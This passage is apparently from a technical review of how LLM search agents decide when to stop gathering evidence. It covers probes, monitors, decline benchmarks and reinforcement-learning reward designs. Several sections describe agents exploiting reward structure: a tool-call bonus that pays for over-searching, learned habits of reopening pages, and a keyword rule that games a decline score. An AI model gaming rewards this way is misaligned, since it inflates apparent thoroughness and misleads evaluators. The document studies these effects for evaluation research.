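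Mehta and Datta also built a monitor that uses three partial runs of a question to predict whether that question's runs will be stable. Its AUROC was 0.81 with three runs and 0.97 with ten. These figures appear to come from the easier version of the task, which keeps only the most stable and most variable fifths of the questions. Overlap in retrieved text was the better predictor, so an evaluator with several runs could compare the pages those runs retrieved, without access to the model's internals.

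In a separate experiment, they added an instruction at step 3 to commit to one strategy and stick to it. They compared this with adding neutral filler of the same length and with adding nothing.

| Added at step 3 | Similarity at step 4 | Variation in run length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.922 | 0.112 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.979 | 0.132 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.995 | 0.095 | 90.8% |

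The instruction reduced variation by 28% compared with the filler. It reduced variation by 15% compared with the ordinary agent, but this was not significant after correction, and accuracy did not improve. All four questions that the ordinary agent consistently got wrong stayed wrong. The filler made hidden states more similar but behaviour, if anything, less stable, so a rise in similarity may only mean that the runs share more text.

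### Reading a single run

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's hidden state as input, to find the point in the model's written reasoning where its answer settles. To label that point, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and forced an answer, much as an evaluator can do after each search. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence. Gemma 4 often reached this jump 13–23% of the way through its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b 43–68% of the way. On mathematics problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b detected the jump in 92% of cases and fired too early in 6%. On other tasks, it fired too early in up to 20%.

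These probes detect when a model settles on an answer, whether or not the answer is right. The models gathered no new evidence during these tests, so long reasoning after the jump isn't over-searching.

How early a probe can detect a model's decision varies between tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that probes could read the final answer early on easy questions but only gradually on hard ones. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool, with an AUROC above 0.90. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for the model's decision did about as well as a classifier given only the text (0.63) until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.98 at the end. A probe applied at the end may only be detecting a decision that the model has already written down. Evaluators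 should therefore report where in the reasoning they apply the probe and how well a text-only classifier does.

Probes can sometimes predict success too. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) tested three small coding models on three kinds of task. The better of its two internal methods scored between 0.70 and 0.84, while the probabilities the models gave to their own output scored between 0.45 and 0.70. Mehta and Datta's probes for correctness had failed, scoring between 0.34 and 0.56. The difference may be that Mammen and colleagues had one run each of hundreds of tasks, so their probes could succeed by recognising hard tasks. Their probes also used hidden states from the whole run, so they couldn't give an early warning.

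The most relevant probe for this purpose predicts whether a model needs a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, first made six models answer without tools and recorded which tasks they failed. A probe applied to the hidden state before the model wrote anything predicted those failures with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. Yet the models often called tools on tasks they could solve alone, just as Zhang and colleagues' agents judged results useless and kept searching. When Sun and colleagues used the probe to choose whether each response began with a sentence for or against using a tool, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

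It was fairly easy to tell whether the tasks needed a tool, with simple sums at one extreme and trillion-scale arithmetic at the other. It is harder to tell whether an agent needs a fifth search after four partly useful ones. An evaluator could train a similar probe to predict this by forcing the agent to continue from each stopping point and labelling that point with the result.

### Questions that no evidence can settle

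*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, tested whether material that only looks like evidence makes agents commit. Aggarwal asked 12 models whether a share would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer as commitment.

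| What the model saw | Share of responses that gave an answer |
|---|---|
| The question only | 6.5% |
| Two past prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different company | 3.5% |

In a second experiment, with different cases, models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced the six technical indicators with the same asset's values from an earlier date, and 36.8% with every figure on the panel replaced. The models couldn't have detected the swap, and the real figures didn't predict the price either, so the result shows that an official-looking display makes models answer more often. It doesn't show that they confuse useful evidence with useless evidence.

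Many of these answers were also close to 50%. With the full panel, the models' probabilities were on average 7.7 points from 50%, up from 4.7 with the bare question. If commitment required a probability at least 15 points from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel would be 7.5% instead of 54.0%. Telling a client that a share has a 53% chance of rising is hardly reckless, though the forecasts were slightly less accurate than saying 50% every time. An evaluator who tracked only stated confidence would have missed the 48-point rise in how often models answered.

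An instruction to decide first whether the answer was knowable cut the answer rate from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.

None of this is stopping too early, because another search couldn't have helped. The best response was to decline or say 50% immediately, and a model that searched the web made the opposite error of continuing when it should have stopped.

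### Always answering and always declining

A model that declined every question would look perfect on the unpredictable ones. Aggarwal therefore paired the same panels with questions that could be answered from them, such as whether a listed indicator was above 42.6. The score is the percentage of unpredictable questions declined minus the percentage of answerable questions declined, so a model scores 0 if it always declines (100 − 100) or always answers (0 − 0).

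The table gives results for the fullest panel on cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions. No model declined an answerable question, so each model's score is the share of unpredictable questions it declined.

| Strategy or model | Unpredictable: answered | Unpredictable: declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always decline | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
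| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.1% | 12.5% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.8% | 1.4% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.6% | 19.4% | 19.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.1% | 87.5% | 87.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 66.7% | 66.7 |

Most of the remaining responses were web searches, which is why Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't get the top score even though it never answered. The weather figures are doubtful because the panel included a rain forecast, and ten-day forecasts have some predictive value.

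The models' rates also vary between experiments. In the experiment with replaced figures, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.8% of the time with the real panel and Claude Opus 4.8 only 12.5%, the reverse of their order here. The effect of the panels there came mainly from three Claude models, while four models never answered and three nearly always did.

Another simple strategy to rule out is declining every question that contains the word "will". Every unpredictable question in these sets contained it and no answerable one did, so a program following this rule would score 100. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also uses matched pairs, with 263 tasks in which the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The 17 models it tested scored between 33.0% and 59.5% on this paired measure.

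### A small model trained to decline

Aggarwal then fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. The model never answered on the original 40 share-price cases, whatever the panel showed, but it still answered the matched questions that could be answered from the panel. With only 40 cases, the true rate of answering could still be as high as about 9%. When the model saw two past prices, it chose to search in 27 of the 40 cases instead of declining. A separate test, with answerable questions about the future and unpredictable ones about the present, showed that it hadn't just learned to decline any question in the future tense.

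The training stopped working reliably when the response format left no room for reasoning. When the models could give only a decision and a probability, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78% across 11 trained versions. On unpredictable questions, versions trained on the full set mostly searched when they should have declined. Two versions trained on a slightly smaller set answered every cryptocurrency and weather question, and one of them gave a probability each time, on average 18.5 points from 50%. Evaluators should therefore use the response format the model will have in practice when they test whether it declines to answer.

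### What to use each signal for

| Signal | Reasonable use | Comparison to run beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence at the last step | Choosing which finished runs to examine | Step number and output length |
| Hidden-state similarity across runs | Finding questions where the agent's path varies | Overlap in retrieved text |
| Probe on a single run | Finding when an answer settles, or whether the model needs a tool | A classifier that sees only the text |
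| Answers to unpredictable questions | Checking whether the agent can decline | Matched answerable questions, scored against always answering and always declining |

Before using any of these signals to detect early stops, an evaluator has to check it against forced continuation on a sample of finished runs. A useful signal is strongest at the stops where continuing raises the success rate enough to justify the extra searches. A signal that predicts only that an answer is wrong will also flag runs that failed because of bad queries or poor reasoning.

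The sample should include runs that don't look suspicious. If an evaluator can continue only 100 of 1,000 runs, picking the 100 least confident would miss the runs where the agent stopped early with high confidence. The evaluator could instead continue the 50 least confident runs and 50 chosen at random from the other 950. This would catch some of the confident early stops, and weighting the two groups' results by 50 and 950 would give an estimate of how often the agent stops too early overall.

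## How training changes when agents stop

In reinforcement learning, the reward determines whether an agent gains more by searching again or by answering. The best stopping rule for a given reward can be calculated with simple arithmetic, but agents often learn a different rule because the training method can distort the reward and can only reinforce behaviour the model already sometimes shows.

### What a reward makes worthwhile

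Suppose an outcome reward gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". An agent with a 2% chance of being right earns 0.02 points on average by guessing and zero by declining, so it should guess. If the reward doesn't penalize extra steps, searching doesn't lower the expected reward, as long as the agent can ignore useless results. The best policy is then to use every step that might help and answer, however weak the evidence.

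A discount multiplies the reward by a number such as 0.95 for every step, so a correct answer earns less the later it comes. An agent with an 85% chance of success earns 0.85 on average by answering now. If one more step would give it a chance of p, taking that step and then answering earns 0.95p on average. The agent should therefore continue only if p is above 0.85/0.95, or about 89.5%.

As with a price per bead, the agent has to consider plans longer than one step. After one orange bead from the 85:15 jars, drawing only a second bead fails the 89.5% test, but a plan that adds a third bead whenever the first two differ in color earns 0.882 on average after discounting.

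A length penalty deducts a fixed amount per step instead. When an agent has an 85% chance of being right, a deduction of 0.05 has nearly the same effect as the discount. At 30%, the discounted agent should continue if the next step would raise its chance above 31.6%, while the agent with the fixed deduction needs 35%. A discount therefore penalizes long searches on hard questions less.

| Reward, besides 1 for a right answer | At 85%, continue if the next step lifts success above | Answer instead of declining if success is above |
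|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 85% | 0% |
| Discount of 0.95 per step | 89.5% | 0% |
| 0.05 deducted per step | 90% | 0% |
| 0.05 deducted per step, wrong answers lose 1 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 0.05 deducted per step, declining earns 0.3 | 90% | 30% |

The general rule for wrong answers comes from *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), a method for training search agents. If a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining scores zero, answering is better than declining when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). The same threshold applies to a risky action that gains 1 or loses λ. The penalty also makes evidence more valuable. With the 85:15 jars and a deduction of 0.05 per bead, raising λ from 0 to 3 moves the best stopping point from a lead of two beads to a lead of three.

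Giving an agent credit for declining to answer discourages guessing, but it can also make the agent search less on hard questions. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of being right, and a search would raise this to 27% but reduce the reward by 0.05. Without the credit, the search is slightly worthwhile because it raises the expected reward from 0.20 to 0.22. If declining earns 0.3, the agent should decline immediately.

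### How a training method can cancel a penalty

GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, runs the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each attempt's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Yang, Zeng and Li prove that in a group with no right answers, this division cancels out λ.

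Suppose an agent declines to answer in three of six attempts and answers wrongly in the other three. If λ is 0.1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −0.1, so the average is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The results are the same if λ is 10, so a penalty of 0.1 discourages wrong answers as strongly as a penalty of 10.

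With λ at 0.1, an agent should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9.1%. But agents trained with standard GRPO were declining 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Removing the division step from GRPO made it possible again to control how readily they declined. An evaluator who knows only the reward formula could therefore badly misjudge what the agent learned.

### What outcome rewards do in practice

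Yang, Zeng and Li also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a plain outcome reward on Wikipedia questions, then tested it on questions whose supporting passages they had deleted. The share of these questions it declined to answer fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% across three training runs, as we would expect when declining earns no reward. But the caution it lost was only weakly related to missing evidence. Every model in this comparison declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

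The same training made the model better at finding evidence, so an agent can improve at searching while becoming less likely to report that it found nothing. In one test, the researchers took questions the model answered correctly and added pages that repeated a false answer. With one false page, the trained model retrieved the passage that stated the right answer in 72.0% of runs, compared with 52.6% for the untrained model. With eight false pages, the rates were 31.2% and 20.1%. This fits SeekBench's finding that trained search agents answer less often on poor evidence.

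A trained agent can still stop on poor evidence. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the ordinary collection, 1.89 when eight pages repeated a false answer, and 1.91 when eight pages repeated the true one. It seems to stop when a page states an answer, whether or not the answer is true. SeekBench's judge could easily label the false pages as good evidence, since they are clear and appear to answer the query.

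Outcome training didn't reduce early answers in another set of tasks. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models that process images and text. The models had to find hidden objects, explore a large picture through a small window, or inspect things in a simulated kitchen. An answer counted as early if the leading candidate's posterior probability was below 95% or, in the kitchen, if the agent hadn't yet seen everything the task required. Early answers made up 76–87% of all answers before outcome training and 73–89% after it.

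One reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt gets the same score. By the end of training, 19–53% of the groups had no successful attempt. Successful attempts got the same score whether the answer was a lucky guess or based on evidence.

### Does training on tasks narrow exploration?

Ye, Shi and colleagues argue in *Look Before You Leap* that standard reinforcement learning makes agents explore less. (This is not the paper of the same title about screening commands.) They put agents in three text-based worlds, including a household with objects to find and use, and told them to explore for up to 100 steps without a task. An agent's score was the share it discovered from a list of important places, objects and facts.

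| Model | Average exploration score | Average task success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | 24.9% |
| – trained on tasks | 12.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | 23.4% |
| – trained on tasks | 18.8% | 73.9% |

The trained Qwen2.5-7B stopped exploring after about 9 steps on average, compared with 50 before training. Taking more steps doesn't guarantee broader exploration. In the household world, training raised Qwen3-4B's average from 19.2 steps to 35.5, but its score fell from 35.5% to 32.8%.

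These results support the claim that task training reduces exploration when there is no task. They are weaker evidence that the agents stop too early during tasks, since success roughly tripled and an agent that has learned to fetch a mug has no reason to open every cupboard. The failed runs are more worrying because agents trained only on tasks repeated an action 63.4% of the time in those runs and used just 1.0% of their actions to seek information.

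Search training differs because the agent usually earns the reward by searching. An agent that needs a document to answer can learn to look for it. Training can remove the habit of looking around when it rarely affects whether the agent succeeds. The SeekBench result therefore contradicts a general claim that reinforcement learning makes agents gather less evidence, but not the narrower finding about open-ended exploration.

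Ye, Shi and colleagues reduced the problem by adding one exploration run to training for every five task runs and rewarding discoveries in those runs. Task success rose from 68.4% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.9% to 77.2% for Qwen3-4B. When the agents could also explore before receiving the task, success reached 73.1% and 79.5%, but this gave them up to 100 extra steps. Weak exploration isn't universal, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89.5% on the exploration test without this training.

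### CaRT: pairs that differ in one fact

An agent can also learn from examples of when to stop. Liu, Qu and colleagues built such examples for *CaRT* from their simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, using the diagnosis success rate at each point.

The researchers looked for a question that raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points and used the conversation up to that point as an example of when to stop. They then had GPT-4o repeatedly replace the last question with a less useful one until the success rate fell below 30%, and used that version as an example of when to continue.

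In an invented example, two conversations involve a patient who has had several episodes of chest tightness. In one, the patient answers the doctor's last question by saying that each episode starts suddenly, with intense fear, and passes within minutes. In the other, the last answer is that the patient has two brothers. The conversations are the same length and differ only in the last exchange, so the model can't use length to tell which one is ready for a diagnosis. GPT-4o also wrote a reason for each decision, and the model learned to give a reason before deciding.

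The comparison model received ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples, taken from random points in conversations. In three plotted conversations, it became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. A model trained on the pairs became much more likely to stop at the points where the diagnosis success rate jumped. Adding written reasons made the changes in the likelihood of stopping less abrupt.

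CaRT also beat the fixed-step rule by more than ordinary fine-tuning did. This held even for skin conditions, which weren't in its training set, though its advantage there was smaller. To measure how well models recognised when they had enough evidence, the researchers used 102 conversations and removed the decisive fact from half of them.

| Model | Correct decisions to stop or continue | Classifier using its internal states |
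|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Trained on pairs | 84.9% | 64.5% |
| Trained on pairs with reasons | 66.3% | 77.4% |

The pairs helped a lot, but adding reasons lowered the accuracy of the model's own decisions by 18.6 points. Liu, Qu and colleagues suggest that the model without reasons had overfitted, because the classifier did better on the model with reasons. However, the classifier was tested on only about 31 conversations, and the margins of error overlap widely.

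Reinforcement learning on top of CaRT tended to make conversations longer. The reward was +1 for stopping when the diagnosis success rate was at least 50% or continuing when it was lower, and −1 otherwise. Continuing was rewarded in about 80% of the training examples, so a model that never stopped would average roughly 0.6 per example, which may explain the longer conversations. The reward also doesn't account for how much the next question could help. A question that would raise the success rate from 50% to 90% is clearly worth asking with a 0.95 discount (0.855 against 0.50), but the agent gets −1 for asking it.

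In mathematics, CaRT was used to decide when a 1.7-billion-parameter model should stop reasoning and answer. The model solved more competition problems with fewer tokens, while reinforcement learning again lengthened the reasoning without improving accuracy. The model receives no new outside evidence in this setting. The medical results come from a 3-billion-parameter model and simulated patients, whose brief, consistent answers from a written case may differ from those of real patients.

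### Rewarding an agent for waiting

Sin and colleagues penalise lucky guesses. In a simulator with known rules, a program can calculate the exact posterior at every step, so they can base the reward on the evidence instead of the final answer. Suppose a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent has ruled out two of them. Lifting either remaining cup scores about zero, but naming one before lifting it scores −7.42, even if the cylinder is there.

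Before each action, the agent also lists the answers it still considers possible, but the reward doesn't use this list. The table gives the share of all runs that ended in each way, averaged over the three models.

| Agent | Right, enough evidence | Right, too early | Wrong, too early | Wrong, enough evidence | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 13.5% | 11.0% | 68.9% | 2.6% | 3.9% |
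| Untrained, with the list | 17.4% | 11.9% | 64.7% | 4.6% | 1.4% |
| Outcome reward | 14.0% | 11.0% | 70.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Posterior reward, with the list | 36.8% | 8.1% | 32.4% | 12.8% | 9.7% |

Training with the posterior reward roughly halved early answers and more than doubled correct answers backed by enough evidence. Mainly, agents began to act on their own written lists of possible answers. When the evidence was insufficient and the list still contained several answers, untrained agents answered anyway on 3–68% of turns, depending on the model and task, compared with 0.1–2.2% for trained agents.

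Training didn't make the agents choose more informative steps, and they still misread evidence. Wrong answers with enough evidence rose from 4.6% to 12.8% because agents that used to guess before reaching the evidence now reached it and misread it.

The reward also penalizes an unnecessary step far less than an early answer. Each step taken after the evidence is sufficient usually loses about 0.2 points. In the tasks with hidden objects, the trained agents ended 19% of runs without an answer, compared with 7% for the untrained ones, and nearly all of these runs were games of Minesweeper. One model finished 81 such games without answering, and in 44 of them its last ten turns added no evidence. The trained agents timed their answers much better on the cup-lifting and similar tabletop tasks, taking 2.6 to 3.1 steps, close to the 2.5 taken by a program that knew the exact posterior.

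This method needs a simulator that can calculate the posterior, which an open web search doesn't have. Training still raised the agents' success by 14 to 33 points in the simulated kitchen, which they hadn't trained on and which had no exact posterior available.

### Training in environments with a known best score

In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model in a wider range of simulated tasks. They generated a mathematical problem, such as how much stock to order each week, and solved it with a standard program. A language model then turned the problem into a small world with a story and tools. The agent had to use the tools to discover hidden facts, such as customer demand, and its decisions affected what it could do later. A score of 0 matches a simple default strategy, and 1 matches the best result possible with full information.

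The method produced 3,300 environments for one to three cents each. The researchers used 2,200 of them, covering stock control, delivery routes and negotiation, to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Its average score on five types of problem, three of which weren't in its training, rose from 0.204 to 0.815.

Most of that gain had little to do with when the agent stopped gathering evidence. The untrained model scored only 0.231 even when it was given all the hidden facts at the start, so missing information accounted for very little of its shortfall. Its main difficulty was carrying out a plan over many steps, since it scored 0.962 when the same problems were set as written exercises. After training, it scored 0.875 with the facts revealed and 0.815 when it had to find them.

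An inspection game tests stopping more directly. The agent pays a different amount to inspect each of 14 options, then claims one it has inspected. In one game, the untrained model found an option worth 93.29 after two cheap inspections but went on to inspect all 14, paying 134 in total for a net result of −40.71. The trained model claimed the same option after eight inspections that cost 27 in total, for a net result of 66.29. The six inspections it skipped cost an average of 17.8 each, compared with 3.4 for those it made.

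The example is clear but not typical. Across 100 inspection games, the average score rose only from 0.310 to 0.376. In another type of game, where the agent reveals options one by one and can't return to an earlier one, the average rose from 0.350 to 0.767. These scores compare each result with the best one possible in hindsight, which no agent could reach reliably, so they are better for comparing models than for judging how close either model came to the best stopping rule.

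The untrained model also stopped too early in some tasks. In a stock-selection task, it inspected four of eight items and spent most of its budget, then didn't have enough left for an item it had already identified as valuable, and scored 0. The trained model inspected all eight before choosing and scored 1. Shen and colleagues present these examples as illustrations, and the overall results come from one training run.

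### Rewards for tool calls and evidence

Some rewards encourage agents to search more. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus of 0.5% of the answer reward for each tool call, up to 15% at 30 calls. Wrong answers get no bonus, so an agent can't gain from calls alone. But an agent with an 85% chance of success and no calls would increase its expected reward by making 30 calls, even if they lowered its chance to 74%, because 0.74 × 1.15 is 0.851. Such a bonus may be useful while an agent learns to try different queries, but it also rewards over-searching.

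*SAAS* (2026) does the reverse by penalizing unnecessary searches. If a question doesn't need search, every search lowers the reward. If it does, only searches beyond a minimum number lower it. The penalty applies only when the answer is completely correct, so the agent can't get a higher reward by giving a quick wrong answer. The minimum is hard to set because the shortest successful attempt may be a lucky guess.

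*Harness-1* (2026) uses a simpler turn penalty that begins at 20 turns, so an agent that wastes 15 turns on an easy question receives no turn penalty.

Other methods reward the agent for finding evidence. *EG-GRPO* (2026) lists the facts each training question requires and rewards the agent only at the step where it first finds each one. *SIGHT* (2026) gives the agent 0.2 points if the evidence it has extracted contains the right answer, even when its final answer is wrong. This rewards finding evidence separately from using it, but a passage can contain the right name or date without showing that it answers the question.

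Yang, Zeng and Li add a bonus for retrieving the decisive passage and the pages that lead to it. The agent receives the bonus whether it then answers or declines, so the bonus doesn't affect that choice. Removing the bonus made little difference to their main model. Fine-tuning the model on successful searches before reinforcement learning mattered more. A larger model produced those searches with hints about which pages to find. With eight false pages, the full method retrieved the decisive passage on 25.8% of questions, compared with 9.4% without the fine-tuning stage. Without that stage, the model rarely searched past the false pages, so reinforcement learning had little to reward.

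Agents can also learn wasteful habits during training. *SearchMaster* (2026) found that its agent began reopening pages it had already seen, which produced long runs with little new evidence. It corrected this with a penalty based on how many pages the agent opened relative to its searches. Evaluators who count only tool calls during training could mistake this habit for greater thoroughness.

### Comparing an agent before and after training

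A fair comparison gives the trained and untrained agents the same prompt and response format. In Sin and colleagues' hidden-object tasks, Qwen3.5-4B's success rate rose from 26.5% to 48.5% after training with the posterior reward, but the trained model also listed the possible answers before each action. The untrained model reached 38.1% when it also listed them, so more than half of the apparent gain didn't require training. The choice of format matters too, as it did for the small model that Aggarwal trained to decline.

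Both versions also need the same budget, including steps, results per search and any time to explore beforehand. One search call can contain several queries, so equal numbers of calls don't guarantee equal access to evidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) therefore runs only the first query in each call for every version it compares. The harness has to be the same too. When Sin and colleagues' harness rejected the first answer and prompted the agent to check its evidence, the untrained models' accuracy in the kitchen rose by 6 to 11 points.

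Any test of stopping should report separately the losses from stopping too early, the losses from searching too long, and the share of questions left unanswered. Repeating the test with a different penalty for searching and a different step limit helps show whether the agent learned in training to respond to evidence or only to take the number of steps that suited its training tasks.

An improvement in accuracy can come from gathering more evidence or from using it better. To separate the two, the evaluator groups runs by how strong the evidence was when the agent answered. If f is the share of runs at each level and a is the accuracy at that level, then

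gain = Σ (f_after − f_before) × average a + Σ (a_after − a_before) × average f,

where each average is over the two versions of the agent. The first sum is the gain from answering with more evidence, and the second is the gain from using the same evidence better. Here is an invented example.

| | Share of runs with strong evidence | Accuracy with strong evidence | Accuracy with weak evidence | Overall accuracy |
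|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| After | 60% | 75% | 20% | 53% |

Accuracy rises by 21 points, with 23 gained from gathering more evidence and 2 lost from using it slightly worse. Sin and colleagues found the same pattern in their hidden-object tasks, where the posterior reward added about 27 points through more evidence and took away about 9 through worse use of it.

The test should include unfamiliar tasks as well as new examples of the training tasks. The decisive clue should arrive sooner than in training in some tasks, later in others, and never in a few. Changing the names in a familiar puzzle isn't enough if the clue still arrives at the same step. It's also useful to change the search engine. Yang, Zeng and Li tried their trained agent with two search engines it hadn't used in training, and it still resisted repeated false claims with both.

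To test whether a special reward caused the change, the evaluator also trains a control copy of the model on the same questions for the same number of updates, but with an ordinary outcome reward. Each version needs several training runs because results can vary noticeably by chance. Three runs of Sin and colleagues' method on the same model, with small changes to the settings, scored from 28.3% to 32.1% on the picture-exploration tasks. A two-point improvement from a single run on those tasks would be too small to credit to the reward.
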